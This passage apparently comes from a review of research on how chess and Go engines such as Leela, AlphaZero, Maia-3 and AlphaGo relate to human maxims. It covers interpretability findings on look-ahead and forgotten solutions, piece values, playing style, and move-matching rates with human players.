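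The early choices look like a beginner's rules: use the queen, take something, give check. Sandmann and colleagues describe the sequence as a series of recognizable heuristics of increasing complexity. They base this on reading through examples, but the strength of the layers fits it. They entered the policy from each layer in a tournament, counting layers from 0 so that the last is layer 14:

| Policy read after | Elo |
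|---|---|
| Input only | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, then hardly at all until layer 11, and the last three layers add more than half of the total. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves bears little resemblance to the final ranking, so the network doesn't gradually refine a single answer. The late gain begins at the layer where the attention head Jenner identified carries information back from the third move. Look-ahead may explain part of this gain, although the late layers presumably do much else.

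### Solutions found and then lost

In another puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing mate on the next move. The capture is the top choice at every layer from 0 to 13, and its probability reaches 88 per cent at layer 12. It then falls to 31 per cent at layer 13 and 6 per cent in the final output. The full network gives a higher probability to retreating the queen to c8, which loses.

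The network's value output makes this odder. When the researchers ran the network on the position after the capture, it gave Black a 99.8 per cent chance of winning, compared with 0.3 per cent after the retreat. But at the puzzle position itself, it predicted a loss for Black, in agreement with the policy.

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten when an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final output doesn't. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, along with 23,601 comparable puzzles that the network solves. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the network to give the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves had been played. In 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice. The correct first move is usually a check, a capture or both, and in 68 per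 cent of cases the network replaces it with a quiet move. They also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks.

One could object that the early layers never solved the puzzles. They favour captures and checks, so they will often be right by accident in a set of puzzles with many winning captures. In the queen puzzle, the capture on f1 already had 46 per cent at layer 0, which can't be the result of a calculation two moves deep, and the main alternatives were also captures.

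To answer this, the researchers repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify it with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, cutting the one weight in layer 12 that links the third move to the first reduced the capture's remaining probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent.

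They also tested how often the network needed look-ahead to rank the correct move first. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the same weight cost the move first place in 30 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for the head's strongest other weight. Cutting the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44 per cent. These are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. The results establish that the network often computes a solution and then drops it, but in many of the 8,648 puzzles a bias towards captures may have been enough to rank the correct move first.

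### Steering against caution

The quiet replacements suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers prefer safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's handwritten terms, such as king safety and threats. For each layer they calculated

preference = p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃ + …

where p is the layer's probability for a move and Δ is the change that the move makes in the term. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves its own king's safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn, and 30 per cent to one that worsens it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11.

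Across 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers scored higher on making threats and endangering the enemy king. From about layer 11, the policy shifted toward protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is still a correlation, so the researchers turned to steering. For each term, they computed which small change in the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for it, and averaged these changes over many positions to get a direction. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations of all 64 squares at one layer and ran the remaining layers. A negative multiple reduces the preference. In the queen puzzle, this would mean running the network up to layer 13, pushing the activations away from "reduce the opponent's threats", and checking whether the final layer still chooses the retreat.

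The normal network solved 88.6 per cent of a general set of 10,000 puzzles. The best setting, which weakened the preference for reducing the opponent's threats at layer 13, raised this to 92.4 per cent. The researchers chose the steering strength on half of the puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this with 200 random splits. Steering by threats did much better than steering along 50 random directions, which they put through the same procedure as a control. They then removed 53 forgotten puzzles that were also in the general set and applied the best setting to the remaining 8,595, recovering 71.7 per cent of them.

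Steering restored many lost solutions, but it also found new ones. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed, but failed 129 that the original had solved. The researchers report that steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had ever solved. These figures imply that the network had forgotten about 450 puzzles and had never solved about 700, so nearly half of the new solutions, about 240, were ones that no layer had ranked first before. A bolder network solves more puzzles in general because bold moves tend to be the right ones in puzzles.

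A related worry is that the direction might simply encode a preference for captures and checks, with no connection to safety. In 98 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. The researchers found that Stockfish terms which better distinguish such moves from others also tend to steer better. But three of their four safety-related terms (the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and danger to the enemy king) steered clearly better than this relationship predicts.

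The fourth was the safety of the player's own king, which worked only slightly better than predicted. Steering by it helped only in the last layers and raised the solve rate to at most 90.9 per cent. These results therefore support the chess-book maxim "watch what your opponent is threatening" more than "keep your king safe".

Sandmann and colleagues also note that they ran the causal experiments on a single network and don't know how it implements the preference. They add that Stockfish's terms are only stand-ins for whatever the network represents, and that the preference measure covers one move at a time.

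Still, Lin and colleagues used a different method and reached a similar conclusion, that BT4 underrated the checkmate on h7 because it gave too much weight to defense.

### How search corrects the network

The network learned its policy from search results, so it might have learned from the search to avoid these sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running Leela's self-play search on each forgotten puzzle, with the settings used to generate the training data. On average, the search gave 93 per cent of its visits to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned the solution. More likely, it learned caution from ordinary positions, where caution is usually right, and applied it where it doesn't fit.

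The final layer raises the network's overall strength from 1670 to 2268 Elo. The final policy was closer than layer 13 to the search's result on 93 per cent of the solved puzzles, but layer 13 was closer on 78 per cent of the forgotten ones.

The researchers then let the engine search normally and counted how often it played the correct first move in the forgotten puzzles. They compared the usual policy with one read from layer 13:

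| Positions searched | Usual policy | Policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 44% |
| 8 | 54% | 75% |
| 32 | 78% | 86% |
| 128 | 92% | 95% |
| 800 | 98% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 99% | 99% |

The first figure is 0 by definition, because an engine that evaluates only one position plays the policy's top move. The later recovery comes from Leela's search rule, under which a low policy probability only delays the first visit to a move. Once the search tries the queen capture on f1, the value output rates the new position as almost certainly won, and the search keeps returning to it. The heuristic therefore slows the engine but rarely makes it miss the right move.

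Leela's network both uses heuristics and looks ahead, and the two can conflict. Though very strong, the network has a preference that any chess teacher could name, which changes its moves and sometimes makes it reject a win it had already found. A good player would also hesitate before giving up a queen, then calculate and see that it works. Leela's network does some of that calculation itself, but the search outside the network is often needed to determine whether the sacrifice works.

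The network is "very strong" by human standards but not by engine standards. Jenner and colleagues put its Lichess rating above 2600, while Sandmann and colleagues measured it at about 2100 to 2300 in games against other bots. Both ratings are within the human range, so a human-like preference in this network is not very surprising.

### Turning up the skill setting

If players rely less on heuristics and calculate more as they improve, the change might show inside a network whose strength researchers can adjust. Maia-3, like Maia-2, takes a player's rating as an input. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, David Litman raised this input from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 without changing the network's weights. He tested the version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads each.

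At every setting, Litman removed each head in turn and recorded how much the score of a particular move changed. The average depth of the computation is then

depth = (sum of layer × effect) / (sum of effects)

If a head in layer 2 has an effect of 3 and a head in layer 6 has an effect of 1, the depth is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4 = 3. If the second head's effect grows to 3, the depth becomes 4, although the first head's effect is unchanged.

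The first tests used forks in which one piece attacks both the king and queen. Litman collected 500 for each of four types of piece and kept those that were the network's top choice at every rating setting, between 238 and 368 per piece. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. It rose at each of the 18 steps. Quiet moves also shifted deeper, as did blunders, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers. Blunders became less likely at higher ratings, so the shift doesn't merely reflect growing confidence in good moves.

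A shift to deeper layers at higher ratings does not necessarily mean that the network looks further ahead. Litman compared the shift for each puzzle's solution with the shift for the network's best other move. The solution shifted by an extra 0.15 layers for checkmate in one move and 0.12 for checkmate in three, a difference within the margin of error. If the network had been calculating further ahead at higher ratings, the longer mates should have shifted more. For sacrifices, where Jenner and colleagues found the clearest look-ahead in Leela, the extra shift was indistinguishable from zero.

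Litman proposes another explanation, that an early head does a simple, general job at every rating and more specialized heads add to it at higher ratings. The early head, in layer 2, contributed about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, the contributions of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose, reaching 30 per cent of the total effect. One of these two heads seems to detect squares from which a knight could attack two valuable pieces. If Litman is right, the simpler rules don't disappear as skill increases, but account for a smaller share of the decision.

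The descriptions of these heads are provisional because they come largely from looking at which squares each head connects. Causal tests can also mislead. Early ones suggested that a head in a smaller Maia-3 network detected knight forks, but purpose-built probes in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* (Litman, 2026) later showed that it mainly lowers the scores of pointless knight moves. Avoiding knight moves that have no purpose is also a heuristic, but not the one the early tests had suggested.

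Maia-3 learned to imitate people, so the experiment shows how one network represents the differences between weaker and stronger human players, but not what happens to heuristics beyond human strength.

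## Which maxims do strong engines follow in play, and which do they break?

Anyone can check an engine's moves against a maxim without looking inside its network, and the best engines play far above human level. But researchers have quantified the evidence for only a few maxims. Most of what players believe about engine style comes from experts who studied selected games closely.

### Piece values from AlphaZero's games

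Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, estimated what each piece is worth when AlphaZero plays both sides. The program played 10,000 games against itself at about a second per move, with some randomness in each side's first ten moves so that the games differed. The researchers then predicted the games' results from a weighted sum of the differences in piece counts, and took the best-fitting weights as the piece values. McGrath and colleagues later used a similar method, but fitted the weights to the network's forecasts instead of the results.

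| Values | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Kaufman's, from 1999 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 5 | 9.75 |
| AlphaZero, normal chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, no castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

In normal chess, AlphaZero's value for the knight is within 2 per cent of the textbook value. The bishop is worth slightly more than the knight, as most players believe. The rook differs most from the textbook, at 13 per cent higher, which is enough to change which side some trades favour. By the textbook count, a bishop and a knight are worth the same as a rook and a pawn. They are worth half a pawn more by Kaufman's values, but a quarter of a pawn less by AlphaZero's.

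Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating their values as a gold standard, because AlphaZero's games are longer and less diverse than human games. The rook's value also falls to 5.02 when castling is banned, although its other moves are unchanged. The rook's extra half pawn may therefore reflect the kind of game AlphaZero plays more than the rook itself.

The last row comes from one of nine altered sets of rules for which the researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch. In this one, pawns can also step sideways, which makes them so useful that a knight or bishop is worth only about two pawns, and AlphaZero often traded one for two pawns. The textbook values therefore depend on how pawns move, and the new rules need a different table, though one just as short.

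The piece values don't show how readily AlphaZero gives up material. With the weights from the earlier example, 0.2 for a pawn and 1.0 for a rook, an extra rook gives a forecast of 0.76. With weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the forecast would be 0.46, because more games would be decided by something other than material. The rook is worth five pawns in both cases, so an engine that often sacrifices pieces can still have textbook piece values.

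### How often engines exchange pieces

*AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compared 1,200 grandmaster games with 1,200 tournament games by Stockfish and Leela. Captures made up 20.2 per cent of the grandmasters' moves and 13.0 per cent of the engines'. The gap is partly because the engines' games were longer, and a game can have at most 30 captures. But the engines also tended to have more pieces left at the same stage of the game, so they exchanged later.

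The researchers also measured tension, meaning unresolved threats between the two sides' pieces. They represented attacks, defenses and contested empty squares as links in a network, and used the network's largest eigenvalue, which tends to grow as the network gets denser, as the measure of tension. Tension fell more slowly in the engines' games. Chess teachers tell students not to release tension without a good reason, and the engines seem to follow this advice more strictly than grandmasters do. But high tension alone isn't a sign of skill, since players who moved at random had the most.

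Another maxim is that the player who is ahead should trade pieces. Cerioli and colleagues aligned decisive games at the point where Stockfish's evaluation first gave one side a one-pawn advantage. In both human and engine games, tension peaked soon afterwards and then declined, which they interpret as the leading side simplifying. The decline fits the maxim, but it could also reflect the exchanges that happen in almost every game. A better test would compare how often the leader and the opponent start exchanges.

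An advantage also led to a win less often in games between engines. A player with an advantage of at least one pawn after 20 moves by each side won about 71 per cent of human games and 59 per cent of engine games. Better defense by the engines may explain the difference.

### AlphaZero's style

The fullest account of AlphaZero's style is an expert study, *Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019). It draws on published and unpublished games, mainly against Stockfish 8, which still had a handcrafted evaluation. DeepMind supplied the games, and one of its researchers reviewed the chess content. The book describes much of AlphaZero's play as matching accepted human wisdom, but it also calls some positional "rules" "broken" (the quotation marks are the book's). Sadler and Regan chose games to illustrate themes, so the book can't show how often each theme occurs or fails.

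AlphaZero often pushes its rook's pawn, the pawn on the edge of the board, up the board and leaves it near the enemy king. If AlphaZero's own king has castled on that side, this breaks the advice to leave the pawns in front of the king alone. People had found this exception earlier. In 2007, Magnus Carlsen pushed the rook's pawn in front of his castled king against Vasily Ivanchuk, who could not safely take it, and won. Sadler and Regan present that game as a forerunner of AlphaZero's style.

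AlphaZero also gives up material to make its pieces more active. Players have long accepted that activity can be worth a pawn, so AlphaZero follows this maxim but gives activity more weight. Matthew Lai, an engineer on the project, suggested why a network might do this. If mobility is worth two pawns in one position out of ten and nothing in the rest, a handcrafted evaluation that scores mobility the same way everywhere would give it about 0.2 pawns. That is far too little in the one position and slightly too much in the other nine. A network can learn to recognize the one position and give mobility its full value there.

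A third theme is restricting the opponent's pieces. This is standard advice, but AlphaZero applies it to unusual targets. In one game from 2017, it gave up a rook for a knight and shut Stockfish's queen into a corner, where the queen had only one legal move. In another game, it restricted its opponent's king.

### A pawn for a shut-in king

In the game Sadler and Regan call "Endgame class", Stockfish 8 has White and AlphaZero has Black. Each side has two rooks and six pawns. White also has a bishop and a knight, while Black has two bishops. Black's most advanced pawn is on a3, two squares from becoming a queen, but a white pawn on a2 blocks it. Sadler, a grandmaster, considered the a3-pawn one of Black's best assets. He expected Black to exchange a bishop for the knight and then attack the a2-pawn.

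AlphaZero instead moved a pawn to c5, which attacked White's knight on d4 but blocked the bishop defending Black's pawn on a3. The knight retreated to c2 and captured the a3-pawn a move later, ending up on the edge of the board. Meanwhile, Black advanced the g-pawn three times, to g3, where it guarded f2 and h2. White's king on g1 could then get out only through f1.

Once the a3-pawn was gone, a black rook entered White's position along the a-file. A bishop check from c4 then stopped the king from leaving through f1. Black won the a2-pawn on move 50, which levelled the material again, and exchanged White's more active pieces. In the final position, White's king is stuck in the corner and the white knight is on f6, the kind of secure, advanced square that textbooks recommend, but it can't stop Black's c-pawn from becoming a queen.

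AlphaZero, playing Black, broke the maxim against giving up material. It lost a pawn on move 33 and did not reach lasting material equality until move 50, so this would be a violation even under a test that excused sacrifices regained within five moves. But its compensation was of a familiar kind, with an open file, a passive enemy knight and a trapped enemy king. Players also learn to bring their own king into play in the endgame, and AlphaZero prevented its opponent from doing so.

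Sadler could explain each step afterwards, but the first one had surprised him. He also thought the plan he had expected was probably not bad, so Black's win doesn't prove that keeping the a3-pawn would have been a mistake.

In its openings, AlphaZero also breaks some maxims to follow others. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* describes lines in which the program delays development and king safety, and is willing to trade a bishop for a knight although players usually try to keep both bishops. In one line, a knight returns to its starting square. In return, AlphaZero gets control of the center, more space or more active pieces, all of which chess books also recommend. *Game changer*, a 2019 book review in The Spectator, describes AlphaZero as sacrificing material while keeping its own king safe. Both descriptions can be right if king safety usually matters a lot but occasionally matters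 less than something else.

### Comparing one engine with another

Cerioli and colleagues combined the games of Stockfish and Leela, so their results can't show whether the two engines play differently. Few studies from 2025 or 2026 compare the styles of the two engines, or of successive versions of either one. Researchers usually compare strength instead. For example, Monroe and colleagues give the difference between Stockfish 16 and 17 as about 46 Elo, but readers can't tell from that figure whether the newer version sacrifices more or attacks earlier.

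*Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining engine search with a model of human play, describes Stockfish's evaluation as based on material and Leela's as a learned probability of winning. The contrast was sharper when Stockfish's evaluation was handcrafted. Stockfish's network now trains on Leela's scores, and the unit of its evaluation is defined by the chance of winning.

The other evidence is an expert's impression. In the 2025 championship final between Stockfish and Leela, one engine gave up a rook for a lesser piece, which reminded Sadler of a Stockfish game from 2020 (*Whole-board play!*, Sadler, 2025). Stockfish still had its handcrafted evaluation then. If the resemblance is real, engines didn't need a neural network to reach this kind of position.

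### Go's corners and edges

In Go, a group of stones can surround territory or have influence, meaning it will help in later fights nearby. According to one old maxim, players should not invade early at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner. The invader gains the corner, but the opponent gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, later began to invade there early. Baker and Fan (2017) explain in *Innovations of AlphaGo* why this worked. In the textbook sequence, the invader plays exchanges that secure the corner but also strengthen the opponent's wall. AlphaGo left those exchanges out. Its corner was slightly less safe, but it could still escape along the side or finish the sequence later, and its opponent gained much less influence. The objection to the old sequence was therefore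 sound, and AlphaGo avoided the problem by playing a different sequence. Professionals soon tried the new sequence.

AlphaGo also broke a proverb that links the fourth line to influence, the third to territory and the second to defeat. In one game, it placed six stones along the second line as Black. These moves strengthened White and surrounded only about four points of territory, but they kept White's groups apart. AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides and gained a winning advantage.

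Another proverb about the second line, "six die, eight live," can't be broken in this way. It means that a row of six stones there can be killed, while a row of eight survives. *Go Proverbs* (2025) adds that the fate of a row of seven depends on who moves first. This proverb summarizes a calculation, so a stronger player will get the same answer. The proverb about lines of the board is a judgment of what usually works, and the answer can depend on the rest of the board.

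AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, changed its standard sequences during training. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tracked its corner play over three days. After 10 hours, it preferred a weak corner move. After 47 hours, it most often played a 3-3 invasion in the corner, a sequence also common among professionals, but it later switched to a new variation.

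Self-play could lead a Go program to abandon a sequence that is just as good as its replacement. In chess, AlphaZero's separate training runs settled on different replies in the Ruy Lopez. However, Lai told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero often discards known openings because it finds refutations. To tell which happened in Go, someone would have to use a strong engine to measure how many points the old sequence loses.

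### A test for proverbs

KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, is well suited to testing Go proverbs because it predicts the final score as well as the winner. No published study seems to have used it to test them systematically. The closest is *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds test positions for Go programs based on language models. Some of the positions concern *sente*, the initiative. The researchers had KataGo evaluate each candidate move separately, then compared the predicted scores to check that the moves had the intended relative values.

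The same method could test the second-line proverb. A researcher would collect positions where playing on the second line is a serious option, then compare KataGo's predicted score after the best second-line move and after the best move elsewhere. If the move elsewhere were better by two points on average but worse in one position out of ten, the proverb would be a good default with known exceptions. If the second-line move were usually better, the proverb would be wrong.

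A different engine would probably give similar results. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compared KataGo with Leela Zero, another Go engine, on 50 positions. Even where the two engines differed most, they broadly agreed on which groups were alive and where the main territories lay.

### Is a broken maxim a dead one?

Shannon expected any chess principle to have counterexamples, so a single counterexample doesn't refute a maxim. A maxim has failed only if players who follow it where it applies generally do worse than players who ignore it. AlphaZero's best sacrifices don't show this, because they are selected cases. By this standard, the Go maxim "do not invade early at the 3-3 point" probably has failed as worded. A revised version, "invade, but leave out the exchanges that strengthen the wall", is nearly as short, and a player can follow it in the next game.

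Such refinements are less convincing when someone writes them after seeing the move. "Give up a pawn to shut in the enemy king" describes the endgame above, but AlphaZero must often have had the chance to do this and played something else. Unless the rule also accounts for those cases, a player can't use it to decide when to make the sacrifice. If Lai is right about selectivity, the hard part is knowing when, and that knowledge may be spread across the network's weights. Kramnik told Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, that AlphaZero seemed to find meaning in some patterns that make little sense to people.

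Baker and Fan describe one game in which AlphaGo let White take three corners in return for influence across the board, and another in which it gave influence away. They conclude that the value of influence depends entirely on context. Neither "value influence more" nor "value influence less" describes AlphaGo's play in both games, so a useful rule would have to specify the context.

Researchers have begun to search for such rules automatically. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) looks for properties that distinguish one set of positions from another, then tests them on positions not used in the search. In one example, three properties the method had already found hold after AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a stone on the fifth line, but not after KataGo's three highest-ranked alternatives. These properties describe how the resulting positions differ, but they may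 not be why AlphaGo chose the move. For the six highest-scoring Go models, the researchers measured how well the explanations generalize on 24 positions each, too few to show how often a player who relied on such a rule would go wrong.

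## Do stronger engines agree less with human moves?

An engine can follow the same maxims as human experts and still choose different moves. Researchers measure agreement by the move-matching rate, the share of positions in which two players, human or machine, choose the same move. In the 2021 discussion of the AlphaZero study, Gwern Branwen suggested that this rate follows an inverted U, with a program agreeing more with experts as it improves, then less once it has passed them. Gwern thought one of DeepMind's Go papers showed such a curve, but warned that this might be a false memory. If the curve exists, the fall in agreement would parallel the far side of Olah's graph, where a model's concepts become alien.

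### What the Go papers show

The most likely source is the AlphaGo Zero paper. Silver and colleagues trained one network by self-play and a second, with the same design, to predict the moves in a large collection of amateur games. They later trained a larger network by self-play for 40 days, then checked how often each network's top choice matched the move played in a separate set of professional games.

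| Network | Training | Professional moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Human-trained | 3 days on amateur games | 54.3% |
| Self-play, smaller | 3 days | 49.0% |
| Self-play, larger | 40 days | 51.3% |

A network trained on human games predicted professional Go players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero, which learned through self-play, but it played much worse. AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

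But the paper doesn't report an inverted U, and the stronger of its two self-play networks matched professionals more often. If you ordered an untrained network, the human-trained one and the self-play ones by strength, agreement with human moves would peak in the middle, and that peak may be what Gwern remembered. It would come from the difference in training, because a network that imitates people naturally matches them best.

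These figures are also weak evidence about play beyond human level, because they describe networks without search. On the paper's Elo scale, the larger network alone rates 3,055, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol rates 3,739, and the complete program rates 5,185. The network that matched 51.3 per cent of professional moves may therefore not have reached the strength at which agreement is supposed to fall.

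Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, tracked how often the program's moves matched those in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015 over a whole self-play run. The match rate reached about 46 per cent by training step 125,000 of 1.5 million, then levelled off for the remaining nine tenths of the training. The program kept improving during this plateau, and by the end it won 60 per cent of its games against an earlier version that had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals 20–0.

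### What a fall would require

If every position had a single best move, agreement would have two parts:

agreement = share where both find the best move + share where both make the same mistake

As an engine improves, it shares more of the experts' best moves and fewer of their mistakes. Suppose experts find the best move in 50 positions out of 100. A fairly strong engine finds it in 45 of those 50 and repeats the experts' mistake in 10 of the others, so it agrees with them in 55. A perfect engine agrees with them in exactly 50. Agreement falls only because the shared mistakes disappear, and it can't fall further because the experts still find the best move in half the positions.

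An engine trained on human games learns many human mistakes, so its agreement with human moves can fall a lot as it gets stronger. A self-taught engine shares fewer of those mistakes, which may be why ELF OpenGo's agreement curve is flat.

### Stockfish and Leela against amateurs

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran a larger test in chess. They sorted Lichess games into nine groups by player rating, from the 1100s to the 1900s, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. The table gives each engine's match rate for the group it matched best.

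| Leela version (Leela's own rating scale) | Match rate | Stockfish search depth | Match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 26.3% | 1 | 39.1% |
| 1600 | 31.4% | 5 | 35.4% |
| 2200 | 37.1% | 9 | 39.8% |
| 2700 | 40.2% | 11 | 40.6% |
| 3200 | 46.0% | 15 | 41.1% |

Leela's rate of agreement with human moves rises at every step. Stockfish's dips at depth 5, then climbs and nearly levels off between depths 11 and 15, although those versions differ considerably in strength. Neither engine's rate peaks and then declines. Of the Stockfish versions, the strongest is the best at predicting a weak player's moves, even though weaker versions are closer to that player's level.

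The players in this test were amateurs, and the engines date from 2020 or earlier. Today's stronger engines could still match grandmasters' moves less often than older engines do.

The same study did find one clear drop in agreement with human moves. The researchers built Maia, a family of nine networks based on Leela's design, each trained on 12 million human games from one rating group. Maia predicts a move from its policy alone. When the researchers added a small tree search, it matched human moves less often, by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search normally makes a network play better, so it probably removed some of the human mistakes that Maia had learned to predict.

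*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, a later program that avoided this loss. Allie uses a search adapted to human play, and its match rate rose slightly with search, from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent.

### How predictable are people?

A match rate of 46 per cent sounds low, but people with the same rating often play different moves in the same position. Suppose 100 players face a position, and 50 choose move A, 30 choose B and 20 choose C. An engine has to pick one move, so it can match at most 50 of them. Over many positions, the highest possible match rate is

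ceiling = average share of players who choose the most common move

In a position where 50 per cent of players choose move A, 30 per cent choose B and 20 per cent choose C, an engine that chooses from the position alone can match at most 50 per cent of their moves. This limit holds even if the engine reasons as people do. Two of these players picked at random would agree only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38 per cent of the time, so an engine that played A would agree with the players more often than they agree with each other.

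Nobody knows the exact ceiling on the share of human moves a predictor can match, but it must be at least as high as the best predictor's score under the same conditions. On the 1900-rated group, the best Maia network matched 52.9 per cent of moves and the best Leela network matched 46.0 per cent. Leela, which was trained without human games, therefore matched 87 per cent as many moves as a network built to imitate those players.

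The current standard for predicting human moves is Maia-3, from the Chessformer project. Monroe and colleagues report that it matched 57.1 per cent of moves on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, compared with 55.9 per cent for Allie, the previous best, and 52.0 per cent for the older Maia-2. Part of the difference arises because Maia-3 receives the previous seven positions as well as the current one, and players' earlier moves often reveal their plans. *Otter* (2026) reports a larger effect in another model, which matched 47.6 per cent of moves from the position alone and 55.2 per cent with the game's history and the clock. An engine that picks the best move from the board has no use for most of this extra information, so 57 per cent is a high standard for it.

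Which human moves remain unpredictable depends partly on the individual player and partly on the time left on the clock. *Matilda* cites earlier work in which retraining Maia on one player's games raised its accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, although this took at least 5,000 games. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) gave a network of Maia-3's design the time each player had left. On games from May 2026, under Maia-3's own test rules, it matched 57.88 per cent of moves, compared with 57.46 per cent for Maia-3. Improvements this small may mean that human moves can't be predicted much better, or only that this kind of network is close to its own limit.

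McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also compared the engines with one another. The strongest Leela and the deepest-searching Stockfish chose the same move in 47 per cent of positions, only slightly more often than Leela matched the 1900-rated players. So two engines that are both far stronger than those players also disagree with each other in about half of positions.

Leela agreed much more often with the Maia network for 1900-rated players, choosing the same move in 63 per cent of positions. Maia picks the move that such players are most likely to make, which leaves out individual slips and preferences. So when Leela disagrees with individual people, it is often over moves that most of their peers wouldn't have played either. Agreement with Maia also rose with Leela's strength, from 28 per cent for the weakest version to 45 per cent for the middle one and 63 per cent for the strongest.

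### Equal moves and easy moves

In *A ceiling for human expertise*, Gavin Leech concludes that even the best humans must play a suboptimal move at least half the time, because AlphaGo Zero plays far better than any human and differs from professionals on about half of their moves. Leech extends this conclusion to experts in other fields. The argument assumes that any move other than AlphaGo Zero's choice is worse, but in many positions several moves are equally good, or so close that the difference will hardly ever affect the result.

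Suppose two players, Ann and Ben, face the same ten positions, and an engine picks the best move in every one. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half.

| Positions | Expected score lost by a different move | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 obvious recaptures | 0.40 each | Matches all 4 | Matches all 4 |
| 5 quiet positions with two good moves | 0.01 each | Matches none | Matches all 5 |
| 1 position with a single saving move | 0.50 | Finds it | Misses it |
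| **Match rate** | | **50%** | **90%** |
| **Total expected score lost** | | **0.05** | **0.50** |

Ben agrees with the engine far more often than Ann but loses ten times as much. The recaptures also raise both match rates but provide no information about either player. Without the recaptures, Ann's rate is 17 per cent and Ben's is 83 per cent.

Real games show the same effects. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that both Maia and Leela matched people more often when the best move was much better than the second best, as with a recapture. Tian and colleagues note that early moves in Go leave more room for choice than later ones, so match rates settle at different levels in different stages of the game. A researcher could therefore raise or lower an engine's match rate just by choosing different positions.

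In Dziwniel and Lu's data, players short of time were easier to predict but played much worse. Their network matched 54.8 per cent of moves by players with more than half their time left, and 59.1 per cent of moves by players with less than a twentieth left. In a similar comparison of move quality, the average loss rose from 60 to 136 hundredths of a pawn.

A better measure is the loss in expected score:

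loss = expected score after the best move − expected score after the move played

Expected score is a better measure than pawns because losing the same number of pawns doesn't always matter equally. A player who drops from nine pawns ahead to seven will still win, but one who drops from level to two pawns behind will probably lose. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg converted Stockfish's scores into chances of winning, using how often Lichess players had won from positions with each score. They counted a move as a blunder if it reduced the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

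The measure needs an evaluator, preferably an engine stronger than the one being tested, because an engine's own evaluation will nearly always show its choices losing nothing. A fair test of the inverted U would count a disagreement only when the evaluator finds a difference between the two moves of, say, at least 0.05 in expected score. It would also report separately how often the human move was better. None of the studies above did this for engines of increasing strength, so they are evidence against the conjecture but don't settle it.

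### People moving toward the engines

Agreement can also change because human play changes. Facebook AI Research (2019) compared ELF OpenGo's choices with 87,000 professional games from 1700 to 2018. Agreement tended to rise over the three centuries, long before anyone could have copied a computer, as one would expect if people and programs were both approaching the same good moves. It then jumped in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, although the researchers caution that players may have improved for some other reason.

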